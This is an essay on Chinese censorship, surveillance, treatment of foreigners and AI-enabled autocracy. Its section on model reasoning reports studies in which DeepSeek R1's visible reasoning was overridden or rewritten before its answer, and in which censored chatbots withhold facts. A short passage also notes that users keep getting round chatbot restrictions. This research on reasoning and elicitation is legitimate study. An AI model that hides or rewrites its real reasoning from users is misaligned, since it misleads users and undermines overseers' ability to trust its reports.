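The Chinese government describes these systems as safety measures, as in Yan's *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the official magazine Beijing Review. China has very little violent crime, with an official murder rate of about one per 200,000 people a year, and many residents like having cameras around. But an alarm that goes off when a crowd gathers is as useful for stopping a protest march as for preventing a stampede.

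### What the censors delete

In 2011 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before the censors could reach them, then checked which posts disappeared. About 13 per cent did, according to their 2013 paper, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. Censors were no more likely to delete harsh criticism of leaders and policies than praise. They were much more likely to delete posts about events that might lead people to act together, even if the posts supported the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, for instance, a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang. Censors removed posts about the rumour although nobody was attacking the Party.

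For an experiment published in 2014, the three researchers opened accounts on 100 sites and wrote posts, randomly choosing the content of each. Censors were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to remove posts about protests and other collective action than posts about other events. Whether a post criticised the government made no clear difference to its chance of being removed.

This is probably the best evidence for the hope that a secure Party would let people complain. But Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) re-examined the 2011 data and argued that much of the tolerated criticism concerned policies on which the government had invited comment. Tolerating invited criticism is a much smaller concession than letting people complain freely.

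The limits have also tightened since Xi took power. In September 2013 the Supreme People's Court decided that the author of a defamatory rumour could be jailed for up to three years if 5,000 people viewed it or 500 reposted it. In 2021 a court jailed the blogger Qiu Ziming for eight months for questioning the official number of soldiers killed in a clash with India, although he was not organising anything. In September 2025 the internet regulator began a two-month campaign against posts that spread pessimism, even if they only expressed an opinion, such as that hard work is useless.

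Better technology makes such broad rules easier to enforce. AI now does most of the initial screening, and Baidu and Tencent sell their censorship software to smaller companies, which have to police their own users. Platforms can also push a post so far down the page that hardly anyone sees it, and its author may never find out. People still handle satire and coded language. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found employers asking for "political acumen". The researchers expect future AI to need less of this human help.

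### Making a chatbot conform

A company can try to control what a chatbot will say before anyone asks it a question. Chatbots have had to uphold the core socialist values since August 2023, and a national standard issued in 2025 sets numerical requirements for compliance. Companies must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of 1,000 questions chosen at random. It must also decline at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, but fewer than 5 per cent of permitted questions on subjects such as culture and history.

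Without the last requirement, a company could pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics or history at all. The standard instead pushes companies to build models that give an acceptable version of Chinese history.

A companion set of test questions, from Fudan University and an electronics standards institute, shows that the officials want models to avoid much more than terrorism and protest. It treats "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values, as the censors of 2011 would have. But it puts in the same category a question about how citizens can criticise policy without breaking the law and another about encouraging students to question dominant ideology, so the standard also covers lawful criticism and ordinary teaching.

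Users keep finding ways around the restrictions, and engineers compare their work to Whac-a-Mole. Chinese internet users have long joked that Xi looks like Winnie-the-Pooh, and when someone asked Baidu's Ernie Bot to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, it ended the conversation.

### What a model reasons and what it answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the answer. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 tended to override its own reasoning on sensitive Chinese subjects and give a ready-made nationalistic reply. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites similar work by Qiu and colleagues, who found that R1's reasoning was suppressed or rewritten before it reached the user.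 It also cites Pan and Xu, who found that Chinese models refused more political questions than foreign models did and gave shorter, less accurate answers.

In other tests, the official line already appeared in the reasoning. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's status, and all six Chinese ones failed. R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English, although the older DeepSeek Chat had scored 5 in Chinese. These scores partly depend on which answers the test counts as right on a disputed question. But R1 wrote in its reasoning that it had to convey the core of the One China principle accurately, so it was presenting a government's position rather than weighing the question on its merits.

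The results also depend on who runs the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to R1 and several other models, most of them Western. R1's answers differed unusually from those of the other models, but answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about American politics.

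Ryan and colleagues found more persistent censorship when they asked models to describe photographs of subjects such as the 1989 protests. Alibaba's Qwen often gave no answer when Alibaba ran it, and still left out or recast sensitive details when an American company ran it. ChatGPT was also cautious and did not identify Hu Jintao in a portrait, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules.

Foreigners can get round much of this by running or retraining the open-weight models themselves, but people who use the licensed services in China can't. In the long run, it also matters whether a model withholds facts or never learned them. Researchers can often extract withheld facts, and a later government could stop withholding them. The 5 per cent rule for training data pushes companies towards models that never learned the facts, which would be much harder to repair if no other copies of the facts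 survived.

### A security minister's fears

Chen Yixin, the minister in charge of the Party's secret police, thinks AI is making the Party less safe, while people who hope for freer speech expect it to feel safe once it has superintelligence. The first of six risks he named in his September 2026 essay was that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen mainly meant the political rumours mentioned earlier, which hostile forces could now spread cheaply and in bulk. He also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability.

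Chen does not want China to hold back from AI. In Cowhig's translation, he says that innovation should ultimately satisfy people's hopes for a better life. His remedies include a platform to monitor AI risks, stricter security reviews and new laws, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that he did not mention human extinction. However, the internet regulator named loss of control as a core risk in a framework published soon afterwards.

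The essay is only modest evidence that Xi himself is afraid, because a minister of state security has a strong incentive to find threats, and Western governments also worry about floods of fake posts. It is better evidence of which danger a senior official thinks he should put first.

AI could make the Party both harder to overthrow and more anxious. If more than 500 million Chinese people have used AI products, as Chen says, many of them can now produce a persuasive pamphlet in seconds. Chen blamed "individuals with ulterior motives" as well as hostile forces, so a minister like him would still have people to suspect even if China had no foreign rivals left.

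Better surveillance would also remove one reason for tolerating criticism. Online complaints help Beijing find out which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, and some political scientists think this is why censors used to leave so many complaints up. If AI could read everybody's private messages, Beijing could learn the same things without letting anyone publish them.

The Party could still choose to let people talk, since such precise tools would let it delete only the messages that were bringing people together. But censorship has become broader since 2011, even as the technology improved, which suggests that the Party wants to do more than stop those messages. A leader less anxious than Xi might have used the same tools differently.

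## The Party's treatment of people outside China

The Chinese government says it has no wish to rule foreigners or change how they live. In a speech in Shanghai in July (*Full text*, Xi 2026), Xi called for AI to stay under human control and for countries not to use it to erode the diversity of civilisations. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, or roughly eight a year for each of about 130 countries if shared evenly. He also promised 30 of them an AI weather-warning system.

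The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European group that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Russia. It cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's population, but the share is closer to two-fifths, and China makes up much of that. Few members have much AI of their own, so SESEC wonders whether they will shape the rules or adopt Chinese ones. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that the Thai prime minister was among the leaders who praised the organisation at the conference, but Thailand is not on SESEC's list.

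Xi calls the world he wants a "community with a shared future for mankind", a phrase the Party added to its constitution in 2017. Countries in it would trade, avoid hostile blocs and respect one another's political systems. Many governments like this idea, especially those tired of being lectured by the United States. But Xi's promise in Shanghai to protect diversity referred to "different countries". Uyghurs and Tibetans have no country of their own, so a government could keep this promise while assimilating them.

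### An order without outsiders

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to abolish the distinction between insiders and foreigners. His model is *tianxia*, or "all under heaven". *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* (Zhao 2009) traces it to the Zhou, a tribe of perhaps 70,000 people who overthrew the much larger Shang about 3,000 years ago. The Zhou were too few to control some 1,000 tribes by force, so they needed a system that those tribes would accept.

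In the Zhou system as Zhao describes it, a world government keeps the peace and manages shared rivers and minerals. Member states keep their own economies, customs and values, and people can live and work in any of them. But the world government decides which states are legitimate, and it can send punitive expeditions against those that break universal law. Its army is limited to stop it becoming oppressive. For every six divisions it has, a large state has three, a medium-sized state two and a small state one, so two large states together could match it. Zhao also thinks people may revolt if the world government betrays its duties.

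Zhao admits that the Zhou government eventually proved too weak to control its most ambitious members. A Party with a decisive strategic advantage would be too strong for anyone to threaten revolt, so everyone would be included in its system with no way to leave.

William Callahan, a political scientist quoted in The China Story's *Tianxia 天下*, thinks *tianxia* would update imperial China's hierarchy for the twenty-first century. Yan Xuetong, a leading Chinese scholar of international relations also quoted there, says Zhao's books are about philosophy and not the real world. Xu Jilin, a liberal historian in Shanghai, has proposed a version without the hierarchy. According to China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025), the Chinese state cares less about the content of *tianxia* than about using it to discredit the American-led order. If so, *tianxia* is poor evidence of what Beijing plans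 to build.

### Reaching exiles through their families

In May 2024 Jiang Shengda, an artist from Beijing, was about to address a rally in Paris against Xi's visit when his mother phoned from China. He guessed that the police had made her call, and didn't answer. Officers had been visiting his parents for months. That night they demanded to meet his father and warned him that things would be difficult if Jiang embarrassed "the big leader".

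ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, and its partners interviewed Jiang and 104 other targets in 23 countries. Half said the harassment had extended to their families in China, 60 believed that agents had followed or spied on them, and 22 reported threats or assaults by civilian supporters of the Party. These people were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for other exiles. But their accounts match a 2013 presentation for police in Xinjiang, which lists 18 ways to control people considered a threat. These include pressuring a suspect through parents or a spouse, reducing the suspect's income, and stopping an activist from coming home.

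*Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues, 2026) defines transnational repression as what states or their agents do to silence, deter or punish dissent abroad. Freedom House counts only direct, physical cases, such as assaults, detentions and deportations. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) puts the world total since 2014 at 1,375. China accounts for 319 of these, more than any other country, according to ICIJ's *‘Escalating efforts’*. Freedom House's figure for China was 272 the previous year, and most of the increase probably comes from a single deportation of 40 Uyghur men from Thailand.

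China therefore accounts for 23 per cent of the recorded cases and has about 17 per cent of the world's people, a smaller gap than its reputation suggests. But the count leaves out calls like the one to Jiang, and Freedom House thinks it includes only a small fraction even of the physical cases.

Other governments often carry out the Party's repression abroad. A Thai deputy foreign minister said that sending the 40 Uyghurs back helped Thailand avoid "retaliation from China". In 2026 Malaysia detained and expelled Abdulhakim Idris, a Uyghur activist with an American passport who had come to launch a book. Radio Free Asia's *Investigation exposes China’s global campaign of transnational repression* (2025) reports that local police detained or harassed protesters during at least seven of Xi's 31 foreign trips since 2019.

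A foreign passport gives limited protection. According to Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2026), Chinese authorities have interrogated Uyghur Australians visiting Xinjiang and pressed them to collect information on Uyghurs in Australia. China also held Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, from 2018 to 2021, apparently because Canada had arrested a Huawei executive.

Beijing calls the allegations of transnational repression groundless and says its so-called overseas police stations were service centres for Chinese citizens. However, *China's Surveillance State is Going Global* (Why You Should Care, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an American jury convicted a man of acting as an illegal Chinese agent. He had been accused of helping to run one of the stations in Manhattan.

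China's ethnic unity law, which took effect in July, makes people outside China legally liable under Article 63 if they undermine ethnic unity. Clarke (2026), in *Extraterritorial criminal liability*, quotes a Chinese official who said that calling this "long-arm jurisdiction" was a smear, a denial Clarke finds bizarre. Eight UN experts have criticised the law's effects inside China. *China’s Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress and Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Cheng, 2026) treats its reach abroad as a separate legal problem. Article 63 poses little risk to a Brazilian who never visits China unless Brazil agrees to enforce it.

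### Punishing governments

In 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which is independent of Norway's government, gave the peace prize to Liu Xiaobo. China froze relations with Norway for six years. Norwegian salmon fell from about 90 per cent of China's salmon imports to about 30 per cent, though exporters still got some into China through Vietnam. In 2014 Norway's leaders declined to meet the Dalai Lama, and in 2016 they restored relations by promising not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests".

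Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID in 2020. China then restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal, beef and lobsters. The Chinese embassy also gave journalists a list of 14 grievances, which included critical research and unfriendly reporting. Many Australian exporters found other buyers. The Australian government kept its main policies, and China had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024.

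In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei". China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports went to China, so the pressure on those companies was potentially more damaging than the lost sales.

The United States imposes far more sanctions than China does, and Beijing is right to point this out. But Beijing was punishing criticism, a prize and the name of an office, none of which threatened anyone in China. It also seldom admits that these measures are sanctions, which makes them harder to challenge.

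Other buyers and suppliers limited the damage in all three cases. A country that relied on Chinese AI might find it harder to switch, because a health service that runs on one company's models may need years to replace them, while an exporter can sell barley elsewhere next season. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay by Eric Schmidt, Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, argues that China and the United States can make other countries dependent on their AI without coercing anyone. The translation's introduction objects that calling China an "empire" reflects Western bias.

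Chinese loans give Beijing another kind of influence. Under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, state banks have lent enormous sums to poorer countries. Anna Gelpern and colleagues examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries in *How China Lends* (2021). Many required borrowers to keep the terms secret, and nearly three-quarters kept the debt out of joint negotiations with other creditors. The China Development Bank's contracts treated a break in diplomatic relations as a default, so a borrower that recognised Taiwan might have to repay at once.

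The popular claim that China lends in order to seize ports has much weaker support. Its main example is Hambantota in Sri Lanka, a port that a Chinese company leased for 99 years in 2017. Deborah Brautigam, who studies Chinese lending, points out that Sri Lanka owed more to other creditors and used the lease to raise cash. Chinese loans have also paid for roads and power stations that Western lenders wouldn't fund.

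### Cameras and models for sale

By 2020 at least 80 countries had bought Chinese surveillance systems, according to the political scientist Sheena Greitens. Some were democracies that wanted to reduce crime. Beraja and colleagues, who found that police AI reduced protest in China, report in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. They also found that these buyers' institutions tended to deteriorate around the time of the purchases. But a government that is becoming more repressive may also buy more cameras, so this doesn't show that the cameras caused the decline.

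In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found that Huawei projects in autocracies were followed by more online surveillance, internet shutdowns and arrests for posts. They found no such effect in democracies. This supports Ding's view that Chinese technology doesn't bring dictatorship with it, but it also suggests that the technology can worsen repression for people who already live under one.

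In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Foreigners could therefore use a restricted model more easily on a server in China than on their own, which would leave them dependent on the Chinese host. However, the draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-source models, and the commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse.

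### War and Taiwan

China has fought no major war since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam for about a month and tens of thousands of people died. The United States has since invaded Iraq and Afghanistan. M. Taylor Fravel found in *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) that China had compromised in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often when its leaders faced unrest at home and wanted a neighbour's help. China has been less accommodating at sea, where its navy is now much stronger. It built artificial islands in the South China Sea, rejected an international tribunal's ruling in favour of the Philippines in 2016, and uses water cannon against Philippine boats.

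Taiwan, with 23 million people, is the clearest case of how the Party might treat a population it has never ruled. In white papers in 1993 and 2000, Beijing promised not to station troops or officials there after unification. It dropped this promise from its August 2022 white paper, published days after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Beijing still offered the island its own social system and a high degree of autonomy, but only if China's sovereignty, security and development interests were guaranteed. Beijing's actions in Hong Kong show how far it could limit that autonomy in the name of security.

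That same month Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said on French television that there would be "re-education" in Taiwan after unification, because its leaders had indoctrinated the people. Lu has a record of outrageous remarks, and Beijing distanced itself from one of them in 2023, so he may not have been describing a plan. But the Party has already introduced patriotic education in Hong Kong, and it would have more to change in Taiwan, where about six in ten people call themselves Taiwanese only and fewer than 3 per cent call themselves Chinese only, according to polls by National Chengchi University. FAPA, a Taiwanese American lobby group, argues in *China's New "Ethnic Unity Law" Weaponizes Transnational Repression* (2026) that the ethnic unity law targets Taiwanese identity.

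The Party's record suggests that its treatment of people in Taiwan could vary widely. At Hong Kong's rate of national security arrests, police in Taiwan would arrest about 1,200 people. If they instead detained the same share of adults as in Konasheher county in Xinjiang, they would hold more than two million. Hong Kong is the better guide because Taiwan is also rich and mostly Han. But Taiwan has an army and an elected government, and the Party would expect resistance if it had just taken the island by force.

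The Party regards the Taiwanese as Chinese, and it has so far demanded a shared national identity only from people it counts as part of the nation. This evidence therefore doesn't show how it would treat foreigners, such as Brazilians.

### What Beijing wants

Jessica Chen Weiss, an American political scientist, argued in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019) that China's leaders mainly want to protect their own rule. In her account, they punish foreigners who challenge it and will work with any government, democratic or not, that leaves it alone. The trade disputes and border compromises fit this well.

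Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, used Party documents in *The Long Game* (2021) to argue that Beijing has long had a strategy to displace the American-led order, first in Asia and then worldwide. In his account, Beijing tried to blunt American power after 1989, began building its own influence in Asia after the 2008 financial crisis, and expanded its aims globally after 2016. WAICO looks like part of such a strategy, but Beijing might also have founded it only to protect itself from rules written in Washington.

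Others think China wants to export its system, as Elizabeth Economy, another American China specialist, argued in 2019. In 2017 Xi called China's path "a new option" for other countries, and the Party has since helped pay for a school in Tanzania that trains officials of African ruling parties. But Xi also said that year that China would not ask others to copy its model, and training officials falls far short of forcing a system on anyone.

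Weiss's account fits the evidence best so far, but much of that evidence comes from a time when China was weaker. As a government gains power, it can also come to think it needs more to be safe. Kovrig told ICIJ that the Party's nature hadn't changed, but that it does more now because it can.

### A teacher in Nairobi

If China were only the largest of several powers and Weiss is right, a teacher in Kenya, one of WAICO's founding members, would notice very little. Her government would avoid offending Beijing over Taiwan, but she could still say what she liked about Taiwan. If Doshi is right, Beijing would press Kenya to loosen its military ties with the United States, which would matter to her mainly if the rivalry between China and the United States led to war. If Economy is right, Beijing would give Kenya's ruling party advice and equipment for staying in power. Whether she could safely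 criticise her president would then depend more on Kenyan courts and newspapers than on Beijing.

The accounts differ more if China supplies the AI tutor in her classroom. A Party that wanted only safety would make the tutor avoid discussing the killings of 1989 but let it discuss corruption in Nairobi. A Party trying to displace American order might threaten to cut off the service when Kenya sided with the United States. One that wanted to export its system might have the tutor teach that elections hold poor countries back. Kenyans could avoid much of this by retraining an open-weight model or buying from another supplier, if any still existed.

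If the Party ruled everywhere, Weiss's account could support two predictions. The Party might not care what a Kenyan teacher thought, because no foreign government could threaten it. But anyone who organised against it would be one of its own subjects, so it might watch the Kenyan teacher as closely as it watches a teacher in Nanjing. Its conduct in Hong Kong after 2020, when it kept finding new threats, makes close surveillance more likely. On Doshi's account, the Party might settle for obedience and let Kenyans run Kenya, much as in Zhao's system. On Economy's account, it might put a Party secretary in the teacher's school.

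The teacher would probably have more freedom than a Uyghur has now, because the Party has shown little interest in making foreigners Chinese. That restraint doesn't depend on the Party having rivals, although cheap AI would remove the cost of supervising billions more people. Most of the other limits on the Party come from its rivals. Jiang could speak because France let him, Australia could sell its barley elsewhere, and fear of war with the United States helps to protect Taiwan.

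The Party adopted its policy of not exporting revolution partly because it needed its neighbours' support against a powerful enemy, the Soviet Union. Under Mao, China armed and trained communist rebels in several Asian countries. When Deng visited Singapore in November 1978 to seek support against the Soviets and Vietnam, its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, told him that China's neighbours feared the rebels it backed and the radio broadcasts it ran for them. Within a few years Beijing had closed the stations and cut off most of the aid.

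## Whether wealth that needs no workers would harden or soften the regime

Wealth that needs no workers could make the regime either harsher or gentler. The Party has always needed its people to grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it has had a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. AI that did their work would remove this reason. But it would also make revolt much harder and let the Party satisfy almost any material demand, so the Party might have little to gain from bullying anyone.

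### Why rulers bargain

In 1297 Edward I of England needed money for a war in France, and his barons made him promise not to raise new taxes without consent. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the First World War. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a government's dependence on its people, as for money and military service in these cases, may do more than elections to keep it roughly in line with what they want. This dependence affects dictators too, since they need educated workers to compete with other countries and human police to keep order at home.

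But rulers sometimes mistreat people they need. Slave owners needed slaves, and Mao needed the peasants whose grain the state took in 1959. People gain from being needed only if they can withhold something, by striking, emigrating or hiding part of the harvest. The Party has worked hard to prevent this, for example by banning independent unions. Some of its worst conduct came from wanting people's labour, and AI would remove that motive as well.

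Chinese workers have had some leverage with the Party. After Mao's death, the Party gave up the communes partly because farmers grew more when they could keep the surplus. Its need for workers and tax revenue also helped end the one-child policy and zero-COVID.

### What oil did to politics

Economists call income a rent when it comes from owning something scarce instead of from work. A rentier state is one whose government relies largely on rents from abroad, usually from oil, which few of its people help to produce. The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term this meaning in a 1970 study of Iran.

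*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) collects several explanations of how oil money might keep a dictator in power. He can tax people lightly, so they have less reason to ask what he does with the money. He can buy support with jobs and subsidies, hire more police, and crowd out the independent businesses and associations that might oppose him. An oil economy may also create few of the skilled jobs that give people bargaining power and get them used to thinking for themselves.

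Ross used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to compare their fuel exports with how democratic they were five years later. He allowed for income, religion and their earlier level of democracy. Fuel exports worth 46 per cent of GDP, Kuwait's level in 1995, went with a score about 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale. Exports of other minerals, which come from many parts of the world, had a similar effect. But Ross reports in a footnote that the oil result disappears when he allows for each country's fixed characteristics, in effect comparing each country only with itself at other times.

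In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the claim that oil fuels dictatorship. They argued that bad government could explain both oil dependence and dictatorship, because a badly governed country may develop few other industries, which makes oil a larger share of its economy. When they followed countries over much longer periods, they found that growing reliance on resources was not accompanied by more authoritarian rule, and in many of their tests it was accompanied by more democracy.

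Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and found that most of it came from years when governments collected little oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when the threshold for counting as an oil producer was set higher.

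This is the more convincing account, although the later period covers only about two decades. It suggests that oil helps a dictator only if he can collect the money from it. The same should be true of AI, and the Party's control over China's large firms puts it in a very good position to collect the money AI brings in.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on taxes from machines to behave like a rentier state. The effect could be stronger than with oil, because an oil-rich king still needs human soldiers and clerks and loses revenue when the oil price falls. Jordan, which lived partly on foreign aid and money sent home by emigrants, faced stronger demands for political representation after both fell in the 1980s. A country whose machines supplied its own needs might never have such a fall in income.

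The analogy probably fits China least well on taxation. Personal income tax brings in only about 8 per cent of China's tax revenue, so most people hardly notice what they pay. When villagers rioted over local taxes and fees in the 1990s, the Party eventually abolished the agricultural tax instead of giving them a say in the budget. Chinese people have had more influence as workers than as taxpayers, and AI would take over their work.

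Life in a rentier state can be comfortable. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. They want a tax on the use of AI models before governments lose all incentive to look after their citizens. In a dictatorship, however, such a tax would give the ruler another source of money that does not depend on his people.

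### A general who hesitated

On the afternoon of 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian left a Beijing hospital, where he had just passed a kidney stone, to receive his orders. Students were occupying Tiananmen Square, and Deng had decided the day before to impose martial law. Xu was to send 15,000 soldiers of the 38th Group Army and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the city by 20 May.

*The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (Human Rights in China, 2025), a transcript of Xu's trial, records that he told his superiors the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution. He suggested that if they had to use the army, they keep it in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said that good and bad people were mixed in the crowds and that whoever carried out the order might become a "sinner of history". Prosecutors also accused him of saying that such an order should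 come from the state and not the Party, but he denied saying this.

Xu still passed the order to his army by telephone. Torigian (2026) adds in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the troops after all. By then Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the military commission, had decided to replace him. The 38th set out without Xu on 20 May, and crowds of Beijing residents blocked its way.

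Rumours spread that the army's officers had resigned together, so their superiors assembled them to condemn Xu and promise obedience (MCLC, *army discord*). A military court tried him in secret on 17 March 1990 (Small Wars Journal, *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial*, 2025) and sentenced him to five years in prison (Human Rights in China, *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian*, 2025). On 3 and 4 June 1989, soldiers, including men from his old army, had killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates (The New York Times, *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*).

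Xu caused his superiors a lot of trouble, but he didn't stop them. A refusal works when enough others join in. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, KGB commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, many officers disliked Deng's plan, and seven retired generals wrote a letter asking for a peaceful solution. But Torigian thinks that, for their generation, rejecting Deng would have meant rejecting the Party that gave their lives meaning.

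Xi has studied both cases. He told officers in an internal speech that the Party survived 1989 because the army stayed loyal, and he blames the Soviet collapse partly on the Soviet party's loss of control over its soldiers. An army of robots would free him from depending on soldiers' loyalty. No robot would refuse orders as General Xu did, and protesters could not stop the army by climbing onto lorries and arguing with the drivers.

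### A ruler's sums

An example with invented numbers illustrates how AI could lead a ruler to either harden or soften his rule. Suppose dockworkers in a large port demand their own union. The ruler can grant the demand, repress the workers or ignore them, and he picks whichever option harms his interests least.

If the ruler concedes, he loses 8, because he gives up some control of the port. If he represses the workers, he spends 10 on police and loses another 5 in output, because frightened dockers move less cargo. If he ignores them, he loses nothing today, but he sees a 2 per cent chance that their movement will spread and topple him. He values his power at 1,000, so his expected loss is 20. He concedes because that is the smallest of the three losses.

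Now suppose AI polices the port at a cost of 1 and robots load the ships, so a crackdown doesn't reduce output. Repression becomes the cheapest choice. If AI also makes a successful revolt impossible, the ruler loses nothing by ignoring the dockers, so he leaves them alone. The hopeful forecast of freer speech depends on this last step, which holds only if dissent itself doesn't bother him. If he would pay 3 to have everyone conform, he represses the dockers after all, because policing them costs only 1.

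| Cost to the ruler | Before AI | Cheap repression | Revolt also impossible | Revolt impossible, conformity worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Repress | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignore | 20 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Choice | Concede | Repress | Ignore | Repress |

A ruler in this position tolerates opposition only when he is almost perfectly secure. Before AI, his cheapest response to a movement cost 8, so he would have ignored any movement with less than a 0.8 per cent chance of toppling him. Once repression costs 1, he ignores only movements with less than a 0.1 per cent chance. If AI reduces the cost of repression faster than it reduces the threat to him, he will tolerate less than before.

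With AI, a leader could also become more repressive without changing his opinions, because he would have reason to suppress things he only mildly dislikes. Suppose he finds Arab-style domes or gloomy blog posts distasteful but not dangerous. Before AI, he would suppress them only if being rid of them was worth more than 15 to him, but with AI it need only be worth more than 1.

Abundance could make the ruler more willing to meet material demands. If the dockers wanted better pensions, abundance might cut the cost of conceding from 8 to 0.5, and the ruler would pay unless he shared Xi's worry that welfare makes people idle. But abundance would not reduce what he stands to lose by letting people choose their leaders.

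Nobody knows the real costs of repression, but Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying AI, which is an early sign that repression is getting cheaper. Repression also needn't involve many prisons. Sania and colleagues point out that modern autocrats often manipulate information because it costs less than force, and use threats and harassment to deter people from organising.

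### What wealth did to other autocracies

People who expect the regime to soften have two good arguments. A secure ruler can be more tolerant, and people who have plenty have less to be angry about. Richer countries also tend to be more democratic, as the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset noted in 1959, and South Korea and Taiwan both became democracies after a few decades of rapid growth.

The Gulf monarchies are the closest we have to a test of wealth without workers. They have mostly been generous to their citizens, which counts against the more extreme prediction that rulers who don't need people will let them go hungry. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, housing and other benefits, and his government banned protests. In the same year, 133 citizens of the United Arab Emirates petitioned for an elected parliament with real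 powers. Emirati courts later jailed dozens of people they linked to calls for reform, and in 2024 one court gave 43 dissidents life sentences.

Private life has become freer in some of these countries. Saudi Arabia has let women drive since June 2018, but a few weeks before the change police arrested several of the women who had campaigned for it. Kuwait has been the most open of the Gulf monarchies, with an elected parliament that could question ministers. In May 2024 the emir suspended the parliament for up to four years.

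The Gulf's generosity also has limits. The Saudi king spent the $130 billion when he had reason to fear an uprising, and a ruler nobody could overthrow might have kept more of it. About nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who get few of the benefits citizens get. If the Party ruled the world, it would have to decide whether to treat Kenyans and Brazilians more like citizens or more like migrant workers whose work it no longer needed.

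Singapore is a more encouraging case. It is richer per head than the United States, and the same party has governed it since 1959. In 1966 the government arrested an opposition politician, Chia Thye Poh, and held him for 23 years without trial. It now relies much more on defamation suits and strict rules about protest, and in 2022 it repealed the law against sex between men. The ruling party still won 87 of the 97 elected seats in 2025. But Singapore's economy depends on attracting skilled workers and foreign companies, so the government may have softened because it needed people, and AI would weaken that motive.

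China has been the largest test of the idea that wealth brings democracy. In 1996 Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford, predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015, because by then it would be about as rich as other countries that had made the change. In 2007 he postponed his date for full freedom to 2025. China grew roughly as he expected, but in July 2015 police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists, and Freedom House still rates the country "Not Free".

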